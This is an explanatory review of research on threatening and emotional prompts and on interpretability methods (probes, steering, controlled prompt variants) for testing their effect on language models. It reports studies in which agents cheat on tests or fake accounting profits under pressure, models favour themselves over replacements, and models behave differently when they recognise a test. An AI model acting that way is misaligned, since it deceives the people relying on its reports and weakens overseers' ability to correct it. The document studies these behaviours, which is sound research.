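# Using model internals to test whether threat framing changes how a language model processes a task

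## Threatening prompts and the tools for looking inside a model

Language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generate text in reply to a prompt, and some users put threats in their prompts. Threat framing is wording that threatens harm to the model, or to something else, if a task goes badly, without changing the task. Task content is everything in the prompt that helps determine the right answer or action. For example, if a user writes "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!" before a multiple-choice chemistry question, the threat is threat framing, and the question and its answer options are task content.

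Suppose a researcher submits that question to a model many times, with and without the threat, and the share of correct answers changes. The added sentence caused the change, but the scores do not show how. The model may have processed the sentence as a threat. It may instead have used the information that a mistake would have serious consequences, which a calm sentence could also have supplied. Or the odd wording may have led the model to recognise the prompt as a test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

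Researchers can narrow down how a threatening prompt affects a model with a behavioural ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part of the prompt and compares the outputs. Because different internal processes can produce the same output, researchers can also measure the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads the prompt and writes the answer.

Many users have been hostile to a chatbot, but only a small share of messages are hostile. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted their chatbots. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from people trying out and comparing models, and estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. In these conversations, insults and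 threats built up over a session, whereas most experiments place a single threat before a single question.

### The behavioural record

Threats have had small and inconsistent effects on average accuracy on exam-style questions. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested a popular belief, expressed by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". They used 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The five models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, in versions released between July 2024 and April 2025.

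Each model answered each question 25 times under each of nine wordings. One was the question alone. The others included threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, and offers of a thousand-dollar or trillion-dollar tip. They also included an email saying the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in 100 out of 100 trials.

The study compared eight added wordings with the bare question on five models, which gave 40 comparisons per benchmark. Five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, and 14 of those 15 came from the two Gemini models. Meincke and colleagues concluded that neither threats nor tips reliably improve performance.

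Two of the exceptions are hard to interpret. The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' MMLU-Pro scores because the models engaged with the email instead of answering the question. From the scores alone, a reader could not tell this distraction from a response to the threat. The largest gain, close to 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, came from a story about a mother's cancer treatment. That story also included a murdered predecessor, a billion-dollar reward and an instruction to do the task fully, and any of these could have produced the gain.

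Accuracy on individual questions changed much more, rising by as much as 36 points and falling by as much as 35. Some of this is probably sampling noise. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of about 14 points. A gap of 36 points is about two and a half standard errors, and comparisons across hundreds of questions, eight wordings and five models should produce some gaps of that size by chance.

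*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a smaller study from Pennsylvania State University, had a more striking result. It tested GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones, a difference of two questions out of 50. The significance tests compared repeated runs on the same questions, so they provide little evidence that the effect would hold for other questions. The rude prompts also contained insults but no threats; one of the rudest began "You poor creature".

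The steady rise disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, ran the 50 questions again in February 2026. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. They also added real threats, such as "I will destroy you", and tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, then tested the same four models on a 570-question MMLU set, using a different threat, prefixes of similar length and an instruction to reason step by step.

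| Model | Neutral, May 2026 paper | Threat, May 2026 paper | Neutral, July 2026 paper | Threat, July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

GPT-5-nano lost 11 points under threat in the first paper and none in the second, and the direction of the effect reversed in three of the four models. Too much changed between the two experiments to identify the reason. In the second, the prefixes also differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The neutral prefix included an instruction to answer with a single letter, while the threat included one to answer instantly. Bennett (2026), in *Does being rude to AI work?*, found the same problem in a six-model test of rudeness. Much of the apparent reduction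 in output length disappeared when Bennett varied tone and instructions to be brief separately.

Dobariya and Kumar proposed that the 11-point loss occurs because GPT-5-nano treats hostile wording as an attempt to bypass its safety rules and diverts effort from the question to safety checks. This is a claim about the model's internal processing. They called their framework speculative and noted that it is hard to validate because the models are closed.

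Zhao, Yang and colleagues studied emotion more generally in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (April 2026). They placed a short sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. The main comparison used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. The added sentence mostly changed accuracy very little, and on medical questions "extremely afraid" had little more effect than "afraid". Accuracy varied more on SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, but no emotion helped consistently.

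In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding an emotional sentence before, inside or after the problem changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in any of four models. When they also paraphrased the problem, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points. An experimenter who rewrites the task while adding a threat may therefore measure mostly the effect of the rewriting.

Pressure appears to matter more when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with some freedom in how it reaches a goal. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve a score over up to 30 rounds, with the correct answers available in the workspace. As the user's messages went from mild to insistent, the average round in which agents first cheated fell from 19.67 to 4.08. When the messages included swearing, it rose back to 12.17. Each level of pressure was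 tested in only 12 runs, and the messages demanded results without threatening harm.

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) told an agent keeping a company's accounts that it would be dismissed if the company made consecutive losses. Four models reported the profitable years correctly, but each faked a profit for the last loss-making year in 40% to 80% of its five runs. The threat was also present in the profitable years, so this comparison does not separate the threat's effect from that of the losses.

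Evidence on newer models concerns abuse. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in July 2026 on harmless tasks while the user's messages grew steadily more abusive. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended 24 of 48 conversations outright. Claude Fable 5 ended none, but in 42 of 48 it stepped back and left a way to resume. Guey and colleagues present these results as properties of the generated text and make no claim about internal states.

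### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3-70B has 80 layers, and its vector for each token has 8,192 entries.

Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update and adds it to them. For the token at position *t*, with *h* for the vector and *F* for the computation in layer *l*:

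*h*(*l* + 1, *t*) = *h*(*l*, *t*) + *F*(*l*, *t*)

This running vector is the residual stream. The update *F* can use attention to draw on earlier tokens as well as on token *t*, so the vector at the last token of a prompt can carry traces of a threat made many words before. Researchers often measure the vector there because the model computes the first token of its answer from that position. They have to choose both the layer and the token to measure, and a signal that is clear in one layer may be weak in another.

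### Concept vectors, projections and probes

A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers associate with a concept. The usual way to find one is to run two sets of prompts through the model, one with the concept and one without it, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtract the averages:

*v* = average of *h* over threatening prompts − average of *h* over neutral prompts

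A toy model with two numbers per token illustrates the arithmetic. Two threatening prompts give the activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 5). Two neutral prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). The concept vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

Projection measures how far an activation lies along this direction. We compute it by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A new prompt with activation (3, 2) has a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The neutral average projects to 1.4 and the threatening average to 6.4, so the new prompt lies between them, somewhat closer to the neutral average.

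The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to the concept. If the threatening prompts are longer or contain more exclamation marks, the vector will partly encode length or punctuation. An experiment therefore needs a matched control, a prompt or vector that differs from the tested one only in the property under study.

A probe is a simple classifier or projection that estimates a property from activations. The projection above becomes a probe once someone sets a threshold, for instance at 3.9, halfway between the two averages. A linear probe can also learn weights *w* and an offset *b* from labelled examples and score each activation *h* as *w* · *h* + *b*. Learned weights often separate the examples better than a difference of averages, but they can also reflect accidental patterns in the training prompts. Researchers therefore test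 a probe on prompts they didn't use to build it.

Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three new threatening prompts score 6.0, 5.1 and 3.4, and three new neutral prompts score 4.0, 2.0 and 1.2. The threatening prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

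### Sparse autoencoder features

Concept vectors and probes require the researcher to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations instead. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *f* is the strength of one feature on the current token. There may be tens of thousands of features or more, but nearly all have strength zero on any given token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

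Features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "threats of violence" or "exam questions". The label is a hypothesis, and the feature may also respond to text that the label does not cover. The features also reconstruct each activation imperfectly, so they leave part of it out. They are useful in threat experiments because a researcher can compare all of them with and without the threat, and may find a difference that nobody had thought to look for.

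### Steering and removal

Reading activations can only show that a concept and a behaviour occur together. Researchers test whether the concept causes the behaviour by changing the activations and observing the output.

Steering adds a concept vector to the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, adding 3 times *u* to the activation (3, 2) gives (4.8, 4.4), which projects to 6.4, the average for threatening prompts. If the vector captures what matters about a threat, adding it to the activations for a neutral prompt should produce the same behaviour as a threat. The strength has to be chosen carefully, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output. A matched control adds a different vector of the same length.

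Removal does the opposite, and it has two versions. The first deletes the part of the activation that lies along the concept vector. For (3, 2), that means subtracting 3.4 times *u*, which leaves (0.96, −0.72), whose projection is zero. The second resets the projection to its value under a neutral prompt, here 1.4, which gives (1.8, 0.4).

The two versions can affect behaviour differently. Neutral prompts in the toy model have a projection of 1.4, not zero, so full deletion puts the model in a state that neutral prompts do not produce. If removal cancels the effect of a threat and leaves other abilities intact, the direction probably carries something the effect depends on. Lu and colleagues used these methods after their behavioural tests, and reported that a vector for self-preservation correlated with the misbehaviour and that they could use it to adjust the misbehaviour.

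### Access

A behavioural ablation requires only sending prompts and reading replies, which any paying customer of a commercial model can do. Concept vectors and probes require access to the model's activations at chosen layers. SAE features also require an SAE trained for that model, and usually for that layer. Training an SAE takes a large volume of recorded activations, though developers and academic groups have published SAEs for some models. Steering and removal require the ability to change activations while the model runs.

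Commercial services generally return text and sometimes the probabilities of output tokens, but not activations. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) notes that GPT-4o's precise internal embeddings are not accessible for direct evaluation. Developers can access the activations of their own models, and Anthropic has measured emotion vectors inside its Claude models. Most outside researchers use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hardware still limits which of these models a researcher can run. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-14B needs about 28 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, and Llama 3.3-70B needs about 140.

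Much of the behavioural evidence comes from closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot examine. These include all the models in the Wharton and Penn State studies. An internal mechanism found in an open model may not exist in a closed one such as GPT-5-nano. The main models Zhao and colleagues tested are all open-weight. Their study measured only accuracy, but other researchers could rerun the prompts and record the activations.

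## Rival explanations of a threat effect and prompts that separate them

If an open-weight model answers a question differently when a threat comes first, and its activations also differ, a researcher might conclude that the model processes the threatening prompt distinctly. That conclusion can mean four things, ranging from one that is true of almost any two prompts to one that takes several experiments to establish.

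### Four claims about distinct processing

The weakest claim is that adding a threat changes the model's activations. Adding any sentence changes them, so the change is informative only if it is larger than the one caused by a harmless sentence of similar length and style.

Even then, the size of the activation shift need not predict behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave the small model Qwen 3.5 0.8B impossible coding tasks and then sent follow-up messages in eight tones. A message about a system outage shifted the final-layer activations most relative to a calm message, by 41.0 units, and 3 of 20 answers contained words that signalled a shortcut. A message that openly accepted a shortcut shifted them least, by 24.1 units, but 11 of 20 answers contained such words.

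A stronger claim is that a threat or fear concept is more active than the task content explains. To support this claim, a concept vector or probe built from separate text must score higher on the threatening prompt than on controls with the same task and similar stakes. The researcher should name the concept in advance or confirm the result on new prompts, because a search through hundreds of concepts will turn up some that differ by chance.

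Showing that the concept concerns the model is harder, because a model may also represent fear when a user is frightened or a character in a story is in danger. Separating these cases requires prompts that keep the harm but change its target. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did this in *The Pain Axis* by rewriting hostile messages so that users insulted themselves, for instance changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". They averaged scores across 25 open-weight models, on a scale where 0 is the mean of 420 test conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The pain score for angry insults fell from 0.58 to 0.12, while the fear score fell only from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the fear score therefore did not depend on the model being the target.

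Tagliabue and colleagues could not tell whether their pain score tracked the model or whoever speaks next. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the abuse and the user was about to reply, the average pain score for harm was 0.46, compared with 0.45 before the swap. A score that changes with the target may therefore track the addressee of a message, whether that is the model or the user.

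The strongest claim is that the concept drives the behaviour. If it does, steering toward the concept should produce the behaviour under a neutral prompt, and removing the concept should cancel the behaviour under a threat. Steering alone is not enough evidence, because it may change activations more than any prompt does. When Tagliabue and colleagues added a pain vector to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, the model chose to delete a user's photos rather than flip an inert switch 75% of the time. Abusive conversations activated the same direction without steering, but the model never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials.

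*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering with concept vectors to steering with three matched controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupted unrelated outputs equally. The concept vectors changed the target behaviour, while all three controls had almost no effect on it.

### What else a threat could change

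A threat differs from a neutral prompt in several ways that could change a model's answer even if the model doesn't represent any danger to itself. More than one of these differences can affect the answer at once, and each would change the model's internals differently.

**Vocabulary, length and tone.** Words such as "erased" tend to appear near other words about loss and harm, so a model may give all these words similar vectors whatever the sentence means. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) averaged fixed word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context, over stories about twelve emotions. The story-writing instructions banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, but the averages still separated each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A probe that reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on threatening prompts could therefore be detecting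 vocabulary.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that prompts balanced for topic, style and length can still differ in hidden ways. If the signal comes from differences in word choice, it should survive shuffling the words, and fixed word vectors should predict it nearly as well as activations do.

Emotional tone may have an effect by itself. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones while keeping the quantities the same. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points across 18 models. Rewriting the problems back into neutral language recovered most of the loss, and unemotional paraphrases did not lower accuracy in the same way. However, paraphrasing lowered accuracy in tests by Zhao and colleagues, which also used GSM8K, so each experiment needs its own paraphrase control.

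**Information about stakes.** A threat implies that a mistake has bad consequences, and a system with no concept of fear could respond to that. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*L*, and "I'm not sure" scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is better than abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). At *p* = 0.8, the best choice is to answer when *L* = 1 and to abstain when *L* = 9, so a threat that raises *L* from 1 to 9 would change the output through this calculation alone.

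Models carry information about stakes in their activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. Their chosen probe design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on four datasets outside its training data. They filtered out training examples in which a word such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. If the stakes explanation is right, such a probe should give the same score to a threat and an equally serious calm warning, and the model should behave the same way after both.

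**Implied permission to cut corners.** An ultimatum can suggest that passing the test matters more than how the model does it. In Usman's experiment, the threatening message said that the project would end if the benchmark failed and that nobody was checking the hidden tests. Two of 20 answers contained shortcut wording, compared with none after the calm message. Either the threat or the hint about the tests could have caused those two. The calm message also asked for the most truthful answer, so it was not neutral. If implied permission is the cause, activations under a threat should resemble those under a friendly message that allows shortcuts, and an explicit ban on shortcuts should remove the effect.

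**The threat may signal a test.** Few users threaten to erase a model over a routine task, but safety researchers often write such scenarios, so the threat may raise evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that hypothetical framing roughly doubled how often a model's written reasoning contained signs of test recognition. If this explanation is right, the threat should raise the score on an evaluation-awareness probe, and other prompts that look like tests should produce similar behaviour. The probe needs controls too, because *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that one such probe mostly detected exam formatting.

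A higher fear score after a threat could reflect **the user's emotion**. People who make threats are often angry or desperate, and representing those emotions would help a model predict the conversation. In the tests by Tagliabue and colleagues, the average fear score was 0.38 when users described their own suffering and 0.16 when they directed harm at the model. If this explanation is right, an outburst without a threat should have a similar effect.

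**Planning an emotional reply.** Near the end of a prompt, activations also carry information about the coming answer. If a model is about to apologise or plead, its activations may show an emotional signal because of the words it will write. That signal should grow just before the reply begins and shrink when the prompt allows only a one-letter answer.

The emotion in a reply can differ a good deal from the emotion in the message. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct carried the most accessible information about the user's emotion. In 77% of examples, the reply matched that emotion less closely than the user's message did.

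Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared emotion vectors built while models read passages with vectors built while they wrote stories. The correlation between the two sets' pairwise emotion similarities was 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Changing details of the writing method, such as the layer or the token position, also brought correlations close to zero, so the difference between reading and writing does not explain all of the mismatch.

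### Four versions of one prompt

A set of prompts on a single task can separate several of these explanations. Suppose a user gives a model twelve meter readings from two water pumps and asks for a short report on which pump used less electricity. Each version of the message opens with one of the sentences below or none of them, then gives the readings, and ends with "Write the report using only these readings."

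| Version | Opening sentence | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None stated |
| B | "If you get this wrong, you will be shut down and erased." | Destruction of the model |
| C | "If you get this wrong, the old server will be shut down and erased." | Destruction of something else |
| D | "If you get this wrong, the report will be sent back and redone." | Extra work |

The framing has to come first because a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The researcher records activations at the full stop of the closing sentence. This token is the same in all four versions, so any difference in its activations must come from earlier text. Usman instead measured activations at the last token of each model's answer, so the comparison also included differences between the answers.

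Adding a sentence also leaves the task's wording unchanged. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) instead rewrote each prompt in several framings while trying to preserve its intent. Rewriting suits messages whose tone runs throughout, but it leaves fewer identical tokens to compare.

As a rough approximation, we can treat the average activation for each version as a sum of parts:

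A = *task*

D = *task* + *consequence*

C = *task* + *consequence* + *destruction*

B = *task* + *consequence* + *destruction* + *address* + *harm to the model*

Here *consequence* stands for the information that a mistake has some cost, and *address* for making "you" the subject of the outcome. Subtracting D from B gives:

B − D = *destruction* + *address* + *harm to the model*

The task and the bare fact that mistakes matter both cancel. A comparison of B with A would keep that fact, along with the effect of having an extra sentence at all. B − D is therefore the better measure of what a threat adds beyond ordinary stakes. Subtracting C instead also cancels the destruction:

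B − C = *address* + *harm to the model*

Both B and C are threats, and they share most of their words. What remains is mainly the change of target.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison using behaviour alone. They showed 23 models the benchmark scores of an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the scores twice, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%. Because the scores were identical, the role caused the reversals. But a model that was only playing its part would also reverse its decision, and the same ambiguity applies to B − C.

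### What the subtractions leave in

Losing a model is worse than redoing a report, so B − D still includes a difference in stakes. Version C controls for this only if the model treats the loss of the server as equal in seriousness to the loss of a model. Another check is to use a calm warning, such as "A hospital will buy whichever pump this report recommends." If B scores no higher than this warning on a threat probe, the threat has added little beyond its stakes.

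The *address* part can be large. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 60 kind messages to the model, containing praise, compassion or validation. These messages had an average pain score of −0.03, compared with −0.35 for neutral conversations and 0.43 for harmful ones. Kind messages therefore raised the score above neutral by about 40% as much as harmful conversations did.

A fifth version can remove this part: "If you get this wrong, you will be asked to try again." Call it E. It contains *task*, *consequence* and *address*, so:

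(B − E) − (C − D) = *harm to the model*

This is exact only if the parts combine additively, which is not guaranteed in a transformer. "You" next to "erased" may also have associations that neither word has alone. The result is still more specific than B − C.

The rival explanations also predict different results across the versions. The next table shows the expected change in the signal for each explanation, such as the score on a stakes probe or an evaluation-awareness probe.

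| Explanation | B compared with D | B compared with C | Additional version to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Higher | Similar | Same words in scrambled order |
| Stakes | Higher | Similar if the losses seem equal | Calm warning of a serious consequence |
| Permission to cut corners | Higher | Similar | Ban on shortcuts in every version |
| Test cue | Higher | Higher | Same sentences inside a realistic work email |
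| User's emotion | Higher | Similar | Angry remark with no consequence |
| Planned emotional reply | Higher | Higher | One-letter answer in every version |

All six explanations predict a higher signal in B than in D. A difference between B and C counts against some of them, but either a test cue or a planned reply can still produce it, because a threat to erase an AI is both a familiar test scenario and something the model might answer emotionally.

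### Scrambled words and missing keywords

Scrambling a sentence keeps its words and length but destroys most of its meaning. Version B might become "Erased wrong you shut if be this down will get you and." If the signal is equally strong after scrambling, the words alone could explain it.

It is better to compare B − D with the same subtraction after scrambling both sentences than to compare B directly with its scrambled version. B and its scrambled version also differ in grammar, whereas both scrambled sentences are ungrammatical. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) found that activations for shuffled sentences lay close to those for intact ones but gradually separated from them through the layers. A capable model may still work out the threat from the jumbled words, so a difference that remains after scrambling does not prove that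 vocabulary is the whole cause.

Researchers can also keep the situation but remove the words that name the emotion. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories that evoke an emotion without naming it, each paired with a neutral story of similar length. In one, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. The neutral version has the same family and the same papers, but the fund has grown as usual. Another 48 texts vividly describe scenes with no human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass. Researchers can use these to check whether a probe detects emotion or only rich description.

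Removing emotion words still leaves clues in the vocabulary. A simple sentiment word list distinguished Keeman's emotional stories from their partners, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". This is consistent with Barenholtz's tests, where fixed word vectors also succeeded. Version B could similarly imply the threat without "shut down" or "erased", as in "The last model that got this wrong is no longer running", but it should still be compared with a word-vector baseline.

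### Paraphrases, held-out wordings and changing numbers

With only one sentence per version, readers can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of that sentence's wording, so each version needs several paraphrases. Suppose each wording adds its own random amount to a score, with standard deviation *σ*. The difference in mean score between two versions with *n* paraphrases each then has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*) from wording alone, which is 1.41*σ* with one paraphrase and 0.32*σ* with 20. Running the same sentence many times does not reduce this error.

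Migliarini and colleagues used 23 system prompts, 29 user prompts and 55 requests for a decision, which allow 36,685 combinations. This variety averages out the effects of particular wordings, but not the effects of features that every paraphrase shares, such as the mention of the model's end in every paraphrase of B.

The wordings held out to test a concept vector should differ in kind from those used to build it. A random split is a weak test if both halves contain close variants of the same threat. For example, Barenholtz trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict the coordinates of places. The probes did well on held-out places from continents in the training data, but did worse than guessing the average location when he held out a whole continent. For threats, the equivalent of holding out a continent is to build the vector from shutdown threats and test it on threats of replacement or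 retraining.

The choice of layer or steering strength needs the same care. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined an apparent tendency for steering to emerge as models grew. Once the researchers chose the steering strength on held-out data, steering worked at every model size, with no detectable trend across sizes.

The tightest control on vocabulary is a template in which only a number changes:

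"If you get this wrong, we will delete *N* of your 1,000 backup copies."

The threat grows as *N* rises from 1 to 1,000, while every other word stays the same. An average of word vectors barely changes as a result, and Barenholtz noted that his baseline could not test such graded scenarios. Another template uses the same design, varying only the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking.

A rising score could still reflect the size of the number, since models represent magnitude. A second template, such as "we will reprint *N* of the report's 1,000 copies", can control for this. A third template, about the old server's backup copies, tests whether the score rises faster when the model is the target. The stakes still rise with *N*, so these templates control for vocabulary much better than for stakes.

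### Why some information always remains

A threat is a conditional statement about the world. Anyone who understands version B learns that somebody who cares about the result will judge the answer, and that a mistake will end the model's operation. No control prompt can convey all of this without being a threat, because telling the model it will be erased after a mistake is itself a threat, however calmly the user phrases it.

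Adding a sentence to cancel the information does not work either. "Nobody will really erase you" implies that the user makes false threats, or that the exchange is an exercise. Moving the threat into a story changes whom it concerns. When Tagliabue and colleagues presented their scenarios as dialogue between characters in a book, the typical gap in pain scores between harm to the listener and the speaker's own suffering fell to 22% of its former size. Some of that fall came from a general weakening of the signals, because the overall spread of scores also dropped by nearly half.

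The information a sentence conveys to a model also depends on the model's training text. Threats may have appeared in that text alongside fiction, hard problems or attempts to bypass safety rules, and outsiders rarely know the proportions. Version B can therefore convey different information to two models, and a control that matches the stakes for one may not match them for the other.

Researchers can hold particular pieces of information constant and measure the remaining effect. For example, they can test whether B raised the fear score more than a calm warning with the same stakes-probe score. The broader claim that a model responded "to the threat and not to information" is untestable, because any prompt that contains a threat also contains the information that makes it a threat.

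## Testing whether activations differ by more than the wording

The simplest internal test of threat framing compares whole activation vectors recorded with and without the threat, so researchers don't have to choose a concept such as fear in advance. They either measure the distance between the vectors or train a classifier to tell the framings apart. These tests address only the weakest of the four claims about distinct processing, so their results are informative only when compared with the same measurements for matched controls.

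### Why two texts always differ inside a model

The usual measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Doubling the length of either vector would not change this. Some studies instead report the length of the difference between the vectors, here about 1.41, which would double if both vectors doubled in length.

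In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations in a standard transformer. Exceptions require parameter values that random initialisation and ordinary training have zero probability of producing. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same last-token activations in any model or layer they tested. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of all 100 test prompts from the activations at every token in one layer of GPT-2 Small. Adding a threat to a prompt will therefore almost surely change the activations, even if it has no effect on how the model handles the task.

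A linear classifier with *d* inputs can split up to *d* + 1 typical points in any way, even according to random labels. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 2,000 prompts can fit any labels perfectly. Evidence of a real difference therefore requires, at minimum, that the probe be accurate on new prompts, though wording alone can still produce that accuracy.

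A better measure is a ratio. For the pump prompts described earlier, a researcher could divide the distance between the activations for the shutdown threat and the extra-work warning by the distance between the activations for two paraphrases of that warning. A ratio near 1 would mean that the threat moves the activations no more than ordinary rewording does.

### Emotional rewrites of mathematics problems

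TEMPER, the April 2026 study by Dokme and colleagues, made this kind of comparison and also measured accuracy. It used 900 problems: 400 from GSM8K, 300 from the arithmetic set MultiArith and 200 science questions from ARC-Challenge. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each problem six times, to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The same model then rewrote each emotional version in neutral language without seeing the original. Software, a second model and human reviewers screened the resulting 5,400 emotional–neutral pairs for changes to the mathematics.

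In one problem, Elvis drives at 18 mph, west for 5 hours and then back east for 8 hours, and the question is how far he is from home. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly answered 54 miles. In the disgust version, he drives for "a disgusting 5 hours" and "another revolting 8 hours", and the model answered 234, the total distance driven.

Average accuracy on GSM8K across twelve open models fell from 78.6% to 73.5% with emotional wording and rose back to 77.4% after the wording was neutralised. Across six frontier models, it fell from 96.5% to 94.2% and rose back to 95.0%. Dokme and colleagues summarise the losses as 2 to 10 points, but some individual results fell outside that range. Llama 3.2 3B lost 11 points on MultiArith, while Mistral 7B gained 1.5.

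In 6,388 cases, a model solved the original problem but failed the emotional version, and neutralising the emotional version restored the right answer in 70% of them. Part of that recovery would happen anyway, because a model that usually solves a problem but fails one rewrite of it will often succeed on the next. The average accuracies are safer evidence. On GSM8K, the open models regained 3.9 of the 5.1 points they had lost, but the frontier models regained only 0.8 of 2.3.

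The main control was a set of unemotional paraphrases, matched in length to the emotional versions. They changed accuracy by about 1 point on average, in no consistent direction. On MultiArith, however, the frontier models' accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.5% with either the paraphrases or the emotional versions, so the emotional wording lowered accuracy no more than paraphrasing did.

Further controls on two models separated the effect of emotion from that of odd style. Archaic and bureaucratic rewrites did not lower accuracy. Rewrites that described decay and grime in a flat tone, without emotion words, lowered it by about 3.5 points, so unpleasant subject matter may be enough to distract a model.

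Dokme and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B over all the tokens in each text. The table shows the mean cosine distance from the original problem in these four models and the mean accuracy loss in all eighteen models.

| Version | Accuracy loss (points) | Cosine distance from original |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 6.4 | 0.260 |
| Fear | 5.2 | 0.262 |
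| Sadness | 4.1 | 0.190 |
| Anger | 2.6 | 0.186 |
| Surprise | 2.4 | 0.215 |
| Joy | 1.9 | 0.207 |
| Neutralised | Small | 0.069 |
| Unemotional paraphrase | None consistent | 0.036 |

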